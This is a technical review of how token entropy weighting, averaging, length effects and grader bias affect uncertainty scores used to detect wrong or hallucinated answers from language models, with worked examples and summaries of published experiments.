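It also uses the position of each token, which entropy weights don't take into account. Suppose two solutions each have 2,000 tokens, 1,900 with an entropy of 0.1 nats and 100 with an entropy of 0.9 nats. The 100 uncertain tokens are consecutive in the first solution and spaced 20 tokens apart in the second.

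| Score | One uncertain passage | Scattered uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Self-weighted | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Most uncertain window of 100 tokens | 0.90 | 0.14 |

Only the window distinguishes the two solutions. That could help in reasoning, where isolated words such as "wait" and "but" often have high entropy. A window would average their entropy with that of the predictable text around them, while a long uncertain passage would still stand out. But the model might also produce such a passage while trying alternatives before reaching the right one, so the example doesn't show that windows find more errors.

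A test of this would compare the most uncertain window with the whole-text average on the same reasoning. None of the experiments on code, short answers or images makes that comparison. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) comes closest, but it uses a confidence score to choose among answers to a question about an image, produced by several models or several runs of one model. A score that ranks each model's own answers well can still do badly at this if one model is generally more confident than another.

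Smith and Ferrie tried 34 ways of measuring confidence, including average, minimum and first-token confidence, average and maximum entropy, and several versions of Deep Confidence, a method developed for long reasoning. They tested these on 20 datasets and 24 groups of models, including some models that write out their reasoning before they answer. No way of combining the tokens was reliably best. A method that beat the best single model in one group could do worse than the best single model in another, and the results also changed with the dataset and the wording of the prompt. Asking the models to be brief made the token-based scores more useful.

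## Which errors does entropy weighting miss?

Entropy weighting gives a token less weight when the model's prediction at that position has low entropy. Low entropy means only that the model gave one token most of the probability, and that token can be wrong. If it is part of a false name or date, the uncertainty score gives less weight to the token that makes the answer wrong.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and greedy decoding gives "So the capital is Sydney". In the made-up probabilities below, the model spreads probability across different opening words but puts almost all of it on Sydney when it reaches the city.

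| Token | Probability | Alternatives | Entropy (nats) | Equal weight | Entropy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.40 | Well (0.30), Actually (0.20), Yes (0.10) | 1.280 | 20% | 71% |
| the | 0.95 | its (0.05) | 0.199 | 20% | 11% |
| capital | 0.98 | city (0.02) | 0.098 | 20% | 5% |
| is | 0.98 | remains (0.02) | 0.098 | 20% | 5% |
| Sydney | 0.97 | Canberra (0.03) | 0.135 | 20% | 7% |

Entropy weighting gives "So" 71% of the weight, even though replacing it with "Well" wouldn't make the answer any truer. It also cuts the false name's share from 20% to 7%, and a score that kept only the most uncertain token would ignore the name.

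*Probability-Entropy Calibration* makes a similar point about training, using the sentence "The answer is, umm essentially 5/6". Weights that rise with entropy emphasise "umm", although a wrong digit would do far more harm. In a test that inserted noise tokens into training text, 55% of them were among the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy-based weights. With weights based on the token's probability, the figure was 40%.

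### How often models are confidently wrong

Low entropy is still usually a good sign. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) examined 2,000 answers from a system that looks up documents before it replies. Answers with a combined token entropy below 0.6 were factually grounded 94% of the time, while 72% of those above 1.8 contained hallucinations. But if most answers have low entropy, confident errors can still be a large share of all errors. At these rates, if 80% of answers were in the low range and 20% in the high range, a quarter of the errors would be in the low range.

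Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. They asked each model every question six times and kept the questions it got right every time. When they asked again with an ordinary but differently worded prompt, the models got 4% to 11% of these questions wrong. One model correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

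Between 9% and 43% of such errors counted as highly certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), also found that many such errors persist at high certainty.

Any cut-off between two overlapping groups will leave some errors on the confident side, so the percentages alone don't show that these errors are special. But Simhi and colleagues also found that the same questions tended to produce confident errors under different prompts. For Llama on one question set, the overlap in confident errors between prompts was 26%, compared with 5% for random groups of errors of the same size.

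A model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* tested four models on seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers had the same meaning in 39% to 99% of the wrong cases. Of these cases, 21% to 56% had lower token uncertainty than the median right case. An uninformative score would put about 50% below that median, so token uncertainty helped on some datasets and didn't help on others. It separated right from wrong poorly on summaries of invented financial texts, where models confidently swapped similar names and nearby figures.

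*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model is trained to say "I don't know", that response has entropy as low as a confident correct answer, so the score can't distinguish an honest admission of ignorance from knowledge. The paper also found that the entropy signal reversed on questions about citations.

### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Confident errors don't seem to disappear as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at errors that a model repeated in its greedy answer and all 15 sampled answers. On science questions, larger models made as many of these errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but made far fewer errors that varied between samples.

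Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may make the model more confident in its errors. In Simhi and colleagues' results, about 20% of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 before instruction tuning, and about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9 afterwards.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied wrong answers where the model had given the correct answer's possible first tokens a combined probability of at least 0.2. When the model began with a different token, the average probability of that token rose from 0.31 in an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 in one with 72 billion. In the versions without instruction tuning, it rose from 0.27 to 0.31. Llama models followed a similar pattern.

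Entropy can still help with errors where the model puts at least 0.2 of the probability on the correct answer, because the entropy at the wrong token is then at least 0.50 nats. Errors that come after a correct first token are harder to catch. In the largest instruction-tuned models, when the first two tokens matched an accepted answer but the full answer didn't, the entropy at the second token was only 0.05 to 0.10.

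Some of these may not be real errors. Yeom and colleagues marked an answer correct if its text contained an accepted answer, so they could have marked a correct answer wrong because its form wasn't listed. Their own example of this type of error, "George Washington Carver" instead of "George Washington", would pass that test because it contains the accepted answer.

### When the plain average does better

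Tan and colleagues' results support the defense that a plain average misses confident errors too. They compared right answers with an equal number of wrong ones, which either varied between samples or were repeated in every sample. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over four models and two question sets.

| Signal | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
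| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier on the model's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy is almost true by definition, since the repeated errors are those on which the samples agree. The result for token probabilities, 0.56, is more useful because it shows that they contain little information about these errors. No choice of weights is therefore likely to help much.

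But weighting can make the miss worse when the model has some doubt about the wrong token and more doubt about a harmless one. More doubt about the wrong token can then lower the weighted scores, which makes the false answer look more reliable. Suppose the probability of "Sydney" falls from 0.97 to 0.87 and that of "Canberra" rises from 0.03 to 0.13. Average entropy rises from 0.36 to 0.41, as it should, and average surprisal rises from 0.21 to 0.23. But self-weighted entropy falls from 0.95 to 0.90, because the city token now has a larger share of the weight and "So" has a smaller one. Entropy-weighted surprisal also falls, from 0.66 to 0.60.

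Entropy weighting may miss errors if the most uncertain token is often not the one that decides the answer. Yeom and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for 500 full-sentence answers and located the token where each answer began to name its subject. Entropy was highest at that token in only 20% of answers, and within one token of it in 32%. Wrong answers had higher average entropy than right ones at every position around the deciding token, although individual answers overlapped heavily at the token itself. A difference spread over many tokens favours the plain average, which uses them all, over the maximum, which uses only one token and in this test usually not the deciding one. However, Yeom and colleagues didn't compare the average and the maximum directly.

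Entropy weighting can also hide an unlikely token at a position where the model gave another token nearly all the probability. This can't happen in a model's own greedy answer, because greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

### The first false token and the rest

Many false statements span several tokens, and the model's uncertainty often drops after the first one. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with false or unsupported passages marked token by token. They recomputed the token distributions for four models and tested how well entropy distinguished false tokens from the others.

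The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a false passage but barely above 0.5 for later tokens. The median false passage was six to eight tokens long, so most of the tokens in a typical false passage looked about as certain as the surrounding text.

This is probably because the rest of a name is almost certain once the model has written the start, as with "Shakespeare". The later tokens have low entropy even though they are part of the false statement.

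This pattern is an argument for entropy weighting when the score covers the whole answer. Suppose a false passage has seven tokens, the first with an entropy of 1.50 nats and the other six with 0.10 each. The plain average over the passage is 0.30, but the self-weighted score is 1.10 because the first token gets 71% of the weight instead of 14%. Entropy weighting therefore gives less weight to the tokens that follow the choice of claim, where entropy is no longer useful.

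The benefit depends on high entropy at the first token. If the entropy there is also 0.10, both scores are 0.10. Snel and Oh found that the first token's detectability varied greatly between responses, so the average AUROC overstates how reliable the signal is for any one response.

The figure of 0.8 may also overstate how well entropy detects errors. It comes from comparing the first tokens of false passages with correct tokens of every kind, many of which are in the middle of a word or phrase. The first token of a true name probably also has higher entropy than these mid-word or mid-phrase tokens. A stricter test would compare the first token of a false name with the first token of a true one.

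Falling weights do more harm when the goal is to mark the false words. A filter that flags only high-entropy tokens might highlight the first part of a false name and leave the rest. Errors can also come late in an otherwise correct phrase. *From Tokens to Semantics* gives the example of a model that wrote December 15, 2021 instead of December 15, 2022. Only the year was wrong, so uncertainty about the month or day wouldn't help find the error. Wrong answers on the dataset that included this question had higher entropy at most positions, though, so models aren't always confident when they get a date wrong.

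### What hidden states can add

A model's hidden states may contain evidence of an error that its token probabilities don't show. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a small neural network trained on hidden states from graded answers detected repeated errors far better than token probabilities did. The network's average AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.75 when it was trained on one question set and tested on the other. Adding the hidden states of a second model, which read the first model's answer, raised this to 0.83.

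A second model helps because different models tend to make different confident errors. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated one. Simhi and colleagues found that methods based on certainty did much worse on confident errors than on errors in general, while classifiers trained on hidden states still performed well. These classifiers need graded examples and access to a model's internals. GLU, which measures only how scattered the hidden states are, needs no graded examples.

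*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic problems, some with a false result planted in an earlier step. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model. The best score based on token probabilities or entropies reached only 0.57 to 0.69. These results measure how well each method detects a planted error, which is different from predicting a wrong answer.

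However, the same probe scored between 0.47 and 0.53 at predicting whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer. Tan and colleagues trained their classifiers on right and wrong answers, which may explain why those classifiers were more useful here. The models also didn't make the planted errors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe can catch a model's confident mistakes.

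Goel and colleagues found that maximum token entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for several models, which is what a score would get if it were the same for every answer. This may be due to a measurement problem, in which case the result isn't a fair test of maximum entropy.

### Fine-tuning can raise confidence without raising quality

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of a task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) did this with six models on translation, question answering and school mathematics, then compared 12 confidence scores before and after. By the paper's count, the prediction rejection ratio got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in 104. Of these changes, 43 declines and 47 improvements were statistically significant.

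That count is hard to trust because some scores seem to have the wrong sign. High average log-probability indicates confidence and high average entropy indicates doubt, so once entropy is reversed, the two scores should usually improve or worsen together. In the published results, they move in opposite directions in all 18 combinations of model and task, often by nearly the same amount. For BART on question answering, the ratio rose by 0.626 for log-probability and fell by 0.638 for entropy.

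The most likely explanation is that the researchers didn't reverse the entropy scores, which would make the apparent losses gains. If so, fine-tuning improved average token entropy as a signal in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five exceptions were in mathematics.

The paper also tracked individual answers with two of the scores, and its results for log-probability avoid this problem. For Llama on question answering, 51% of answers gained confidence but didn't improve as fine-tuning continued, while 12% lost confidence as they improved. In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it gave the opposite answer with a confidence of 0.70. Flan-T5 on translation was a strong exception, as 80% of its answers lost confidence as they improved.

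One reason may be that a fine-tuned model gives high probabilities to text that resembles its training examples, whether or not the text is true. The paper found a small link between this resemblance and probability in question answering and mathematics. If a false answer has a familiar format, its tokens may have low entropy and therefore little weight. The experiments didn't include entropy-weighted scores, so it isn't known whether fine-tuning harms them more than the plain average.

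### Entropy in Arabic

Token entropy can also reflect the structure of a language. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) compared six models on the same 772 questions in English and Arabic. They report that token probabilities were systematically lower and more spread out in Arabic, which they attribute to the complexity of Arabic word forms. They gave this as a reason for rescaling the two languages separately but didn't test the explanation. Less Arabic training data could have a similar effect.

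If every token's entropy were twice as high in Arabic as in English, the weights would stay the same but the self-weighted score would double, so a cut-off chosen for English would reject too many Arabic answers. If the extra entropy were mainly in prefixes and endings, the weights would also shift from names toward grammar.

Arabic also makes it harder to separate stop words from content words. The words for "and" and "the", along with some prepositions, attach to the word that follows, so a single written word can contain both a stop word and a content word. An English-style list of separate stop words would miss many of the attached ones.

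Alansari and colleagues trained error detectors on hidden states, attention and token probabilities, separately and together. Hidden states were the most informative, and probabilities were the least consistent. But even the combined detectors didn't always transfer between languages. For the multilingual model Aya, a detector trained on English answers had an AUROC of 0.73 on Arabic ones, compared with 0.76 for one trained on Arabic. For Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, the English-trained detector scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing, while the Arabic-trained one scored 0.79.

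## How can a real gain be told from an effect of length or token count?

Reweighting tokens also changes how a score varies with answer length. If long answers are wrong more often than short ones, a weighting that makes the score rise with length will detect more errors, even if the tokens given more weight are no more informative than the rest.

Suppose that every right answer has 5 tokens and every wrong answer has 20. Each token has a one-in-ten chance of an entropy of 1 nat, and otherwise its entropy is zero. The chance is the same in right and wrong answers, so no single token says anything about correctness. The scores would still have these AUROCs:

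| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 1.00 |
| Sum of entropies | 0.83 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.73 |
| Plain average | 0.58 |

The maximum looks much better than the average because 88% of the long answers contain at least one uncertain token, compared with 41% of the short ones. Even the average does better than guessing, because most short answers have no uncertain token and score zero. Among answers of equal length, all four scores would drop to 0.5.

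### How real scores vary with length

*U-Space* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of length. The researchers kept a question and its answer fixed and forced longer and longer stretches of irrelevant counting into the model's reasoning before the answer. Although the answer's correctness couldn't change, some uncertainty scores rose and others fell, depending on how each score combined the tokens.

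Dividing an uncertainty score by answer length doesn't stop it from varying with length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured this on translation, summarisation and school mathematics. Uncertainty based on the whole answer's probability rose with length, while perplexity and mean token entropy fell. On the mathematics problems, longer solutions were less accurate, so the plain average tended to be lower where errors were more common. A weighting that merely weakened that downward trend would therefore look like an improvement.

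Their remedy fits a straight line to the scores on separate data and subtracts it. For an answer of $T$ tokens with uncertainty $u$, the corrected score is

$$u' = u - (\alpha T + \beta),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the slope and intercept of the line. With the COMET measure of translation quality, the correction raised the prediction rejection ratio of mean token entropy by an average of 0.08. This is a sizeable gain for a method that leaves the weight of every token alone.

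The correction can also remove useful information, because length sometimes predicts quality. For summarisation and mathematics, Vashurin and colleagues therefore added back a second line, fitted to graded answers, that relates length to quality. Mean token entropy gained another 0.08 on mathematics, but some of that gain may come from using length as evidence of error. They left the second line out for translation, saying that quality there hardly depends on length and that most of the trends weren't statistically significant. However, their appendix lists 45 of 72 trends as significant, although most were small.

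Length doesn't distort every comparison. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest, but the uncertainty scores didn't depend on length in any consistent way. The effect of length differs between datasets, so a length check is still worth running.

### When the grader makes mistakes about length

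A score can benefit from length even when long answers are just as accurate as short ones, if the grader is more likely to mark them wrong. Many experiments grade answers with ROUGE-L, the measure of word overlap. Suppose the reference is "Edinburgh" and the model replies "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh". The answer contains the whole reference, so its recall is 1, but only one of its six words matches, so its precision is 1/6. The usual combination of the two, the F1 score, is

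$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{6} + 1} = 0.29.$$

With a pass mark of 0.3, the grader would reject this correct sentence and accept the single word "Edinburgh".

Grading errors that depend on length can create a signal where there was none. If 40 of 50 short answers and 40 of 50 long answers are correct, and all are graded correctly, length predicts which answers are marked wrong with an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader instead marks 10 of the correct long answers wrong, the AUROC rises to 0.62. Unlike random grading errors, these favour any score that rises with length. The maximum over tokens would tend to look better, while an average that falls with length would look worse.

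Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that the AUROC is biased when an uncertainty score and a grader share errors. They then tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders, on four models and four question sets. When graders used word overlap or the similarity of text embeddings, answer length alone was competitive with the real uncertainty methods. When another language model graded the answers, length ranked last.

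They also had four people check each of 450 answers. The language-model graders and a recall-only version of ROUGE-L agreed best with these people. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, but a model could exploit it by listing several possible answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) likewise found that word-overlap grading overstates how well hallucination detectors work, and that using answer length as a detector can work as well as complex methods.

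Answer length can still be a useful uncertainty score with a better grader. When Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged results over several language-model judges, length ranked among the three best methods in 31% of cases. Scoring by the least probable token did so in only 12.5%, but its share rose to 50% with the most favorable grader, the largest increase among 14 methods.

With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. Many reported gains from reweighting tokens are smaller than 0.04. Some of the error should cancel when the same judge is used to evaluate both scores, so small differences aren't necessarily meaningless, but they should be checked with other judges. Tasks with exact checks, such as unit tests for code, avoid biased grading but don't remove the real link between length and difficulty.

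### Averages and sums in TokUR

Whether a score averages or sums token uncertainties can matter far more than how it measures them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, make small random changes to a model's attention weights and combine the resulting predictions. The entropy of the combined prediction is each token's total uncertainty, and a solution's score is the sum of these entropies over its tokens.

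They then tested the effect of dividing by length. The table shows AUROCs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of mathematics problems, first for the average over tokens and then for the sum. Self-Certainty is an earlier measure of confidence.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokUR, total uncertainty | 0.571 → 0.806 | 0.709 → 0.751 | 0.562 → 0.836 |
| Surprisal | 0.554 → 0.794 | 0.690 → 0.737 | 0.538 → 0.826 |
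| Self-Certainty | 0.712 → 0.238 | 0.734 → 0.344 | 0.719 → 0.213 |
| Length alone | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.787 |

On MATH500, averaging TokUR over tokens instead of summing it reduced it from a good detector to one only slightly better than guessing. The paper's main results compare summed TokUR with averaged surprisal, which gives TokUR an advantage of 0.252. When both are summed, the advantage is 0.013. It was about 0.01 on all three problem sets, both for this model and for one with 8 billion parameters. Nearly all of TokUR's apparent gain over surprisal therefore came from not dividing by length.

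Self-Certainty showed the opposite pattern because summing confidence makes long solutions look more certain. Its AUROCs are almost exactly 1 minus those of length, which suggests that the sum measured little besides length.

Token uncertainty still contributed something, since TokUR's sum beat length alone by 0.04 on MATH500 and by 0.09 on GSM8K. But these results suggest that any weighting that makes an average behave more like a sum could improve a great deal on such problems by reintroducing the effect of length.

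*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found an even stronger effect of length. Across eight models on MATH-500, length alone had AUROCs from 0.838 to 0.929. The researchers argue that length is a real signal there because harder competition problems need longer solutions. They also counted hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in solutions by Qwen3-8B. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after they removed the part that length could predict.

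Typical high-entropy tokens in long reasoning include words like "wait." A rule that adds up uncertainty over such tokens could therefore work mainly because longer solutions contain more of them.

### Replacing probabilities with a constant

*Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning models, removed the token probabilities from a confidence score called UQAC but kept its choice of tokens. UQAC traces attention backwards from the final answer to find the reasoning tokens that the answer depends on, then multiplies their probabilities to get a confidence.

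That product depends on how probable the selected tokens are and how many there are. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues kept the same tokens but replaced their probabilities. One version used the average token probability of the whole solution. The other used one constant for every solution by the same model on the same dataset, so only the number of selected tokens could change the product. With a constant of 0.95, for example, a solution with 10 selected tokens would have a confidence of 0.60, and one with 30 would have 0.21.

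Both replacements generally improved calibration in this trial of the Qwen2.5 models. The token count therefore seems to have provided much of the useful information, and UQAC's calibration didn't depend on knowing which selected tokens were unlikely.

This led them to look for a better kind of token to count. Their method runs a second model over the same solution and compares the two next-token distributions, $P$ and $Q$, at each position. The measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

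$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two models' next-token distributions is 1 bit when the models are certain of different tokens and 0 when their distributions are identical. If both models are split evenly between the same four tokens, entropy is high but the divergence is zero. Counting tokens with high divergence is therefore different from counting tokens with high entropy.

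The count-only score turns the number of divergent tokens, $m$, directly into a confidence:

$$c = \max(0.95 - 0.09m,\; 0.05).$$

The table shows averages over eight models and four sets of mathematics problems. Entropy confidence is 1 minus the average token entropy. Lower calibration error is better.

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 42.4% | 0.727 |
| Entropy confidence | 32.7% | 0.732 |
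| UQAC | 30.8% | 0.616 |
| UQAC with the average probability | 23.6% | 0.667 |
| Count of divergent tokens | 13.0% | 0.753 |
| The same count with the average probability | 13.2% | 0.808 |

The count-only score had less than half the calibration error of entropy confidence or UQAC. However, the 13.0% comes from counting divergent tokens, which required a second model, not from using UQAC's own token selection with the probabilities removed.

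UQAC's token selection slightly improved calibration compared with entropy confidence, but it worsened ranking, lowering the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.616. The plain average of token entropy would have been better for finding wrong answers.

The contrast was sharper with DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence. Replacing it with the count of divergent tokens cut the average ECE from 40.2% to 13.7% but lowered the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.67.

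The test conditions also make calibration gains easier to achieve. Li and colleagues balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers before computing ECE. In a balanced sample, giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would give an ECE of zero. Most of the full-solution scores were far too high, so any change that lowered them towards 0.5 would help. Some of the benefit of multiplying many numbers below 1 may come from this general lowering of scores rather than from differences in how many numbers are multiplied.

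They checked whether the number of divergent tokens just measured length. For one model on MATH-500, accuracy fell from at least 97% with no divergent tokens to between 24% and 29% with 11 or more. When they divided the count by the solution's length, accuracy still fell, from at least 97% in the tenth of solutions with the lowest ratios to between 45% and 54% in the tenth with the highest. This is good evidence that the count measures more than length, but they didn't report how well length alone predicted accuracy on the same answers.

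### Controls for a fair test

An experiment on entropy weighting needs several comparisons, because each rules out a different explanation for a higher AUROC.

| Control | What a gain over it would show | Published use |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average and plain sum | The weights do more than change the effect of length | Zhang and colleagues report both forms |
| The same weights, shuffled among tokens | It matters which tokens get the large weights | Hard to find |
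| A random subset of equal size | The selected tokens are better than others, not just the right number | Li and colleagues have a close substitute |
| A stop list alone | Entropy adds something to a fixed list of words | Fadeeva and colleagues tested a list, but not against entropy weights |
| Length alone | The score contains more than length | Zhang and colleagues, Santilli and colleagues, Ielanskyi and colleagues |
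| Thresholds fixed on separate data | The gain doesn't come from tuning on the test | Li and colleagues |

To shuffle the weights, one leaves each token's uncertainty where it is and assigns the answer's weights to its tokens at random. Every token then has an expected weight of $1/T$, so if $\pi$ is the random rearrangement,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t w_{\pi(t)}\,s_t\Bigr] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t = \bar{s}.$$

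When the weights are shuffled among the tokens, the expected score is the plain average of the token entropies. In the six-token example where the city's name had an entropy of 1.60 nats, the self-weighted score was 1.30 and the shuffled versions averaged 0.33. Pairing large weights with large entropies raises the score of right and wrong answers alike, so this difference isn't evidence that the weighting works. The weighted and shuffled scores have to be compared by AUROC.

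Computing the AUROC of each shuffle separately and then averaging the results is more informative than averaging each answer's scores across shuffles, which reproduces the plain average if there are enough shuffles. A single shuffle might put 80% of the weight on "of", so its score is noisy. If entropy weighting beats the typical shuffle but not the plain average, high-entropy tokens are more useful than random ones, but not by enough to make up for relying on so few tokens.

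Random subsets provide the same kind of baseline for rules that keep only some tokens. If a rule averages the scores of $m$ selected tokens, a random subset of that size also has the plain average as its expected score. If the rule adds the scores up, the expected score is $m\bar{s}$, which still depends on the count. Beating the random-subset baseline would show that the choice of tokens matters and not only their number. This comparison would also help in evaluating scores such as GLU, whose published tests don't separate the effect of token selection from that of its other parts.

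UQAC seems to fail a test close to this one. Giving each selected token the average probability of the whole solution produced a better average ECE and a better average AUROC than UQAC itself. This is roughly what one would expect from choosing the same number of tokens at random, although an average over the whole solution is less noisy than a random sample of its tokens.

A stop list is a useful control because it applies the original idea directly. If a plain average without stop words does as well as entropy weighting, the weights don't need to come from entropy. In long reasoning, function words are often among the most uncertain tokens, so the two methods should give clearly different scores.

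Using the raw token count as a baseline can understate how well length predicts errors, because it assumes that errors become steadily more or less common as answers get longer. If errors were most common at medium lengths, the count could have an AUROC near 0.5 even though length was informative. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, addressed a similar problem with question difficulty by scoring each question by the rate of the outcome among other questions of similar difficulty. The same method would work for length.

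Their results also show why such a baseline matters. They used semantic entropy to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one, and without the baseline it would have looked successful on both sets of problems. On made-up arithmetic problems, a rule that used only the number of digits and operations did almost exactly as well as semantic entropy. On GSM8K, semantic entropy clearly beat the difficulty baseline, detecting the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871.

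When length predicts errors, removing its effect from the weighted score is only a partial test. To show whether the score improves on length, the test should also compare length alone with a combination of length and the score, fitted on answers not used in the test. *U-Space* instead computes the AUROC only among answers of similar length, although this leaves fewer answers in each comparison.

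Entropy thresholds, the number of tokens to keep and the power applied to the weights all need to be chosen on data separate from the test data. Trying many settings on the test answers and reporting the best would favour entropy weighting over a plain average, which has no settings to tune. Li and colleagues chose each disagreement threshold using 100 training problems and the smallest model in a family, then applied it to the larger models and the test sets.
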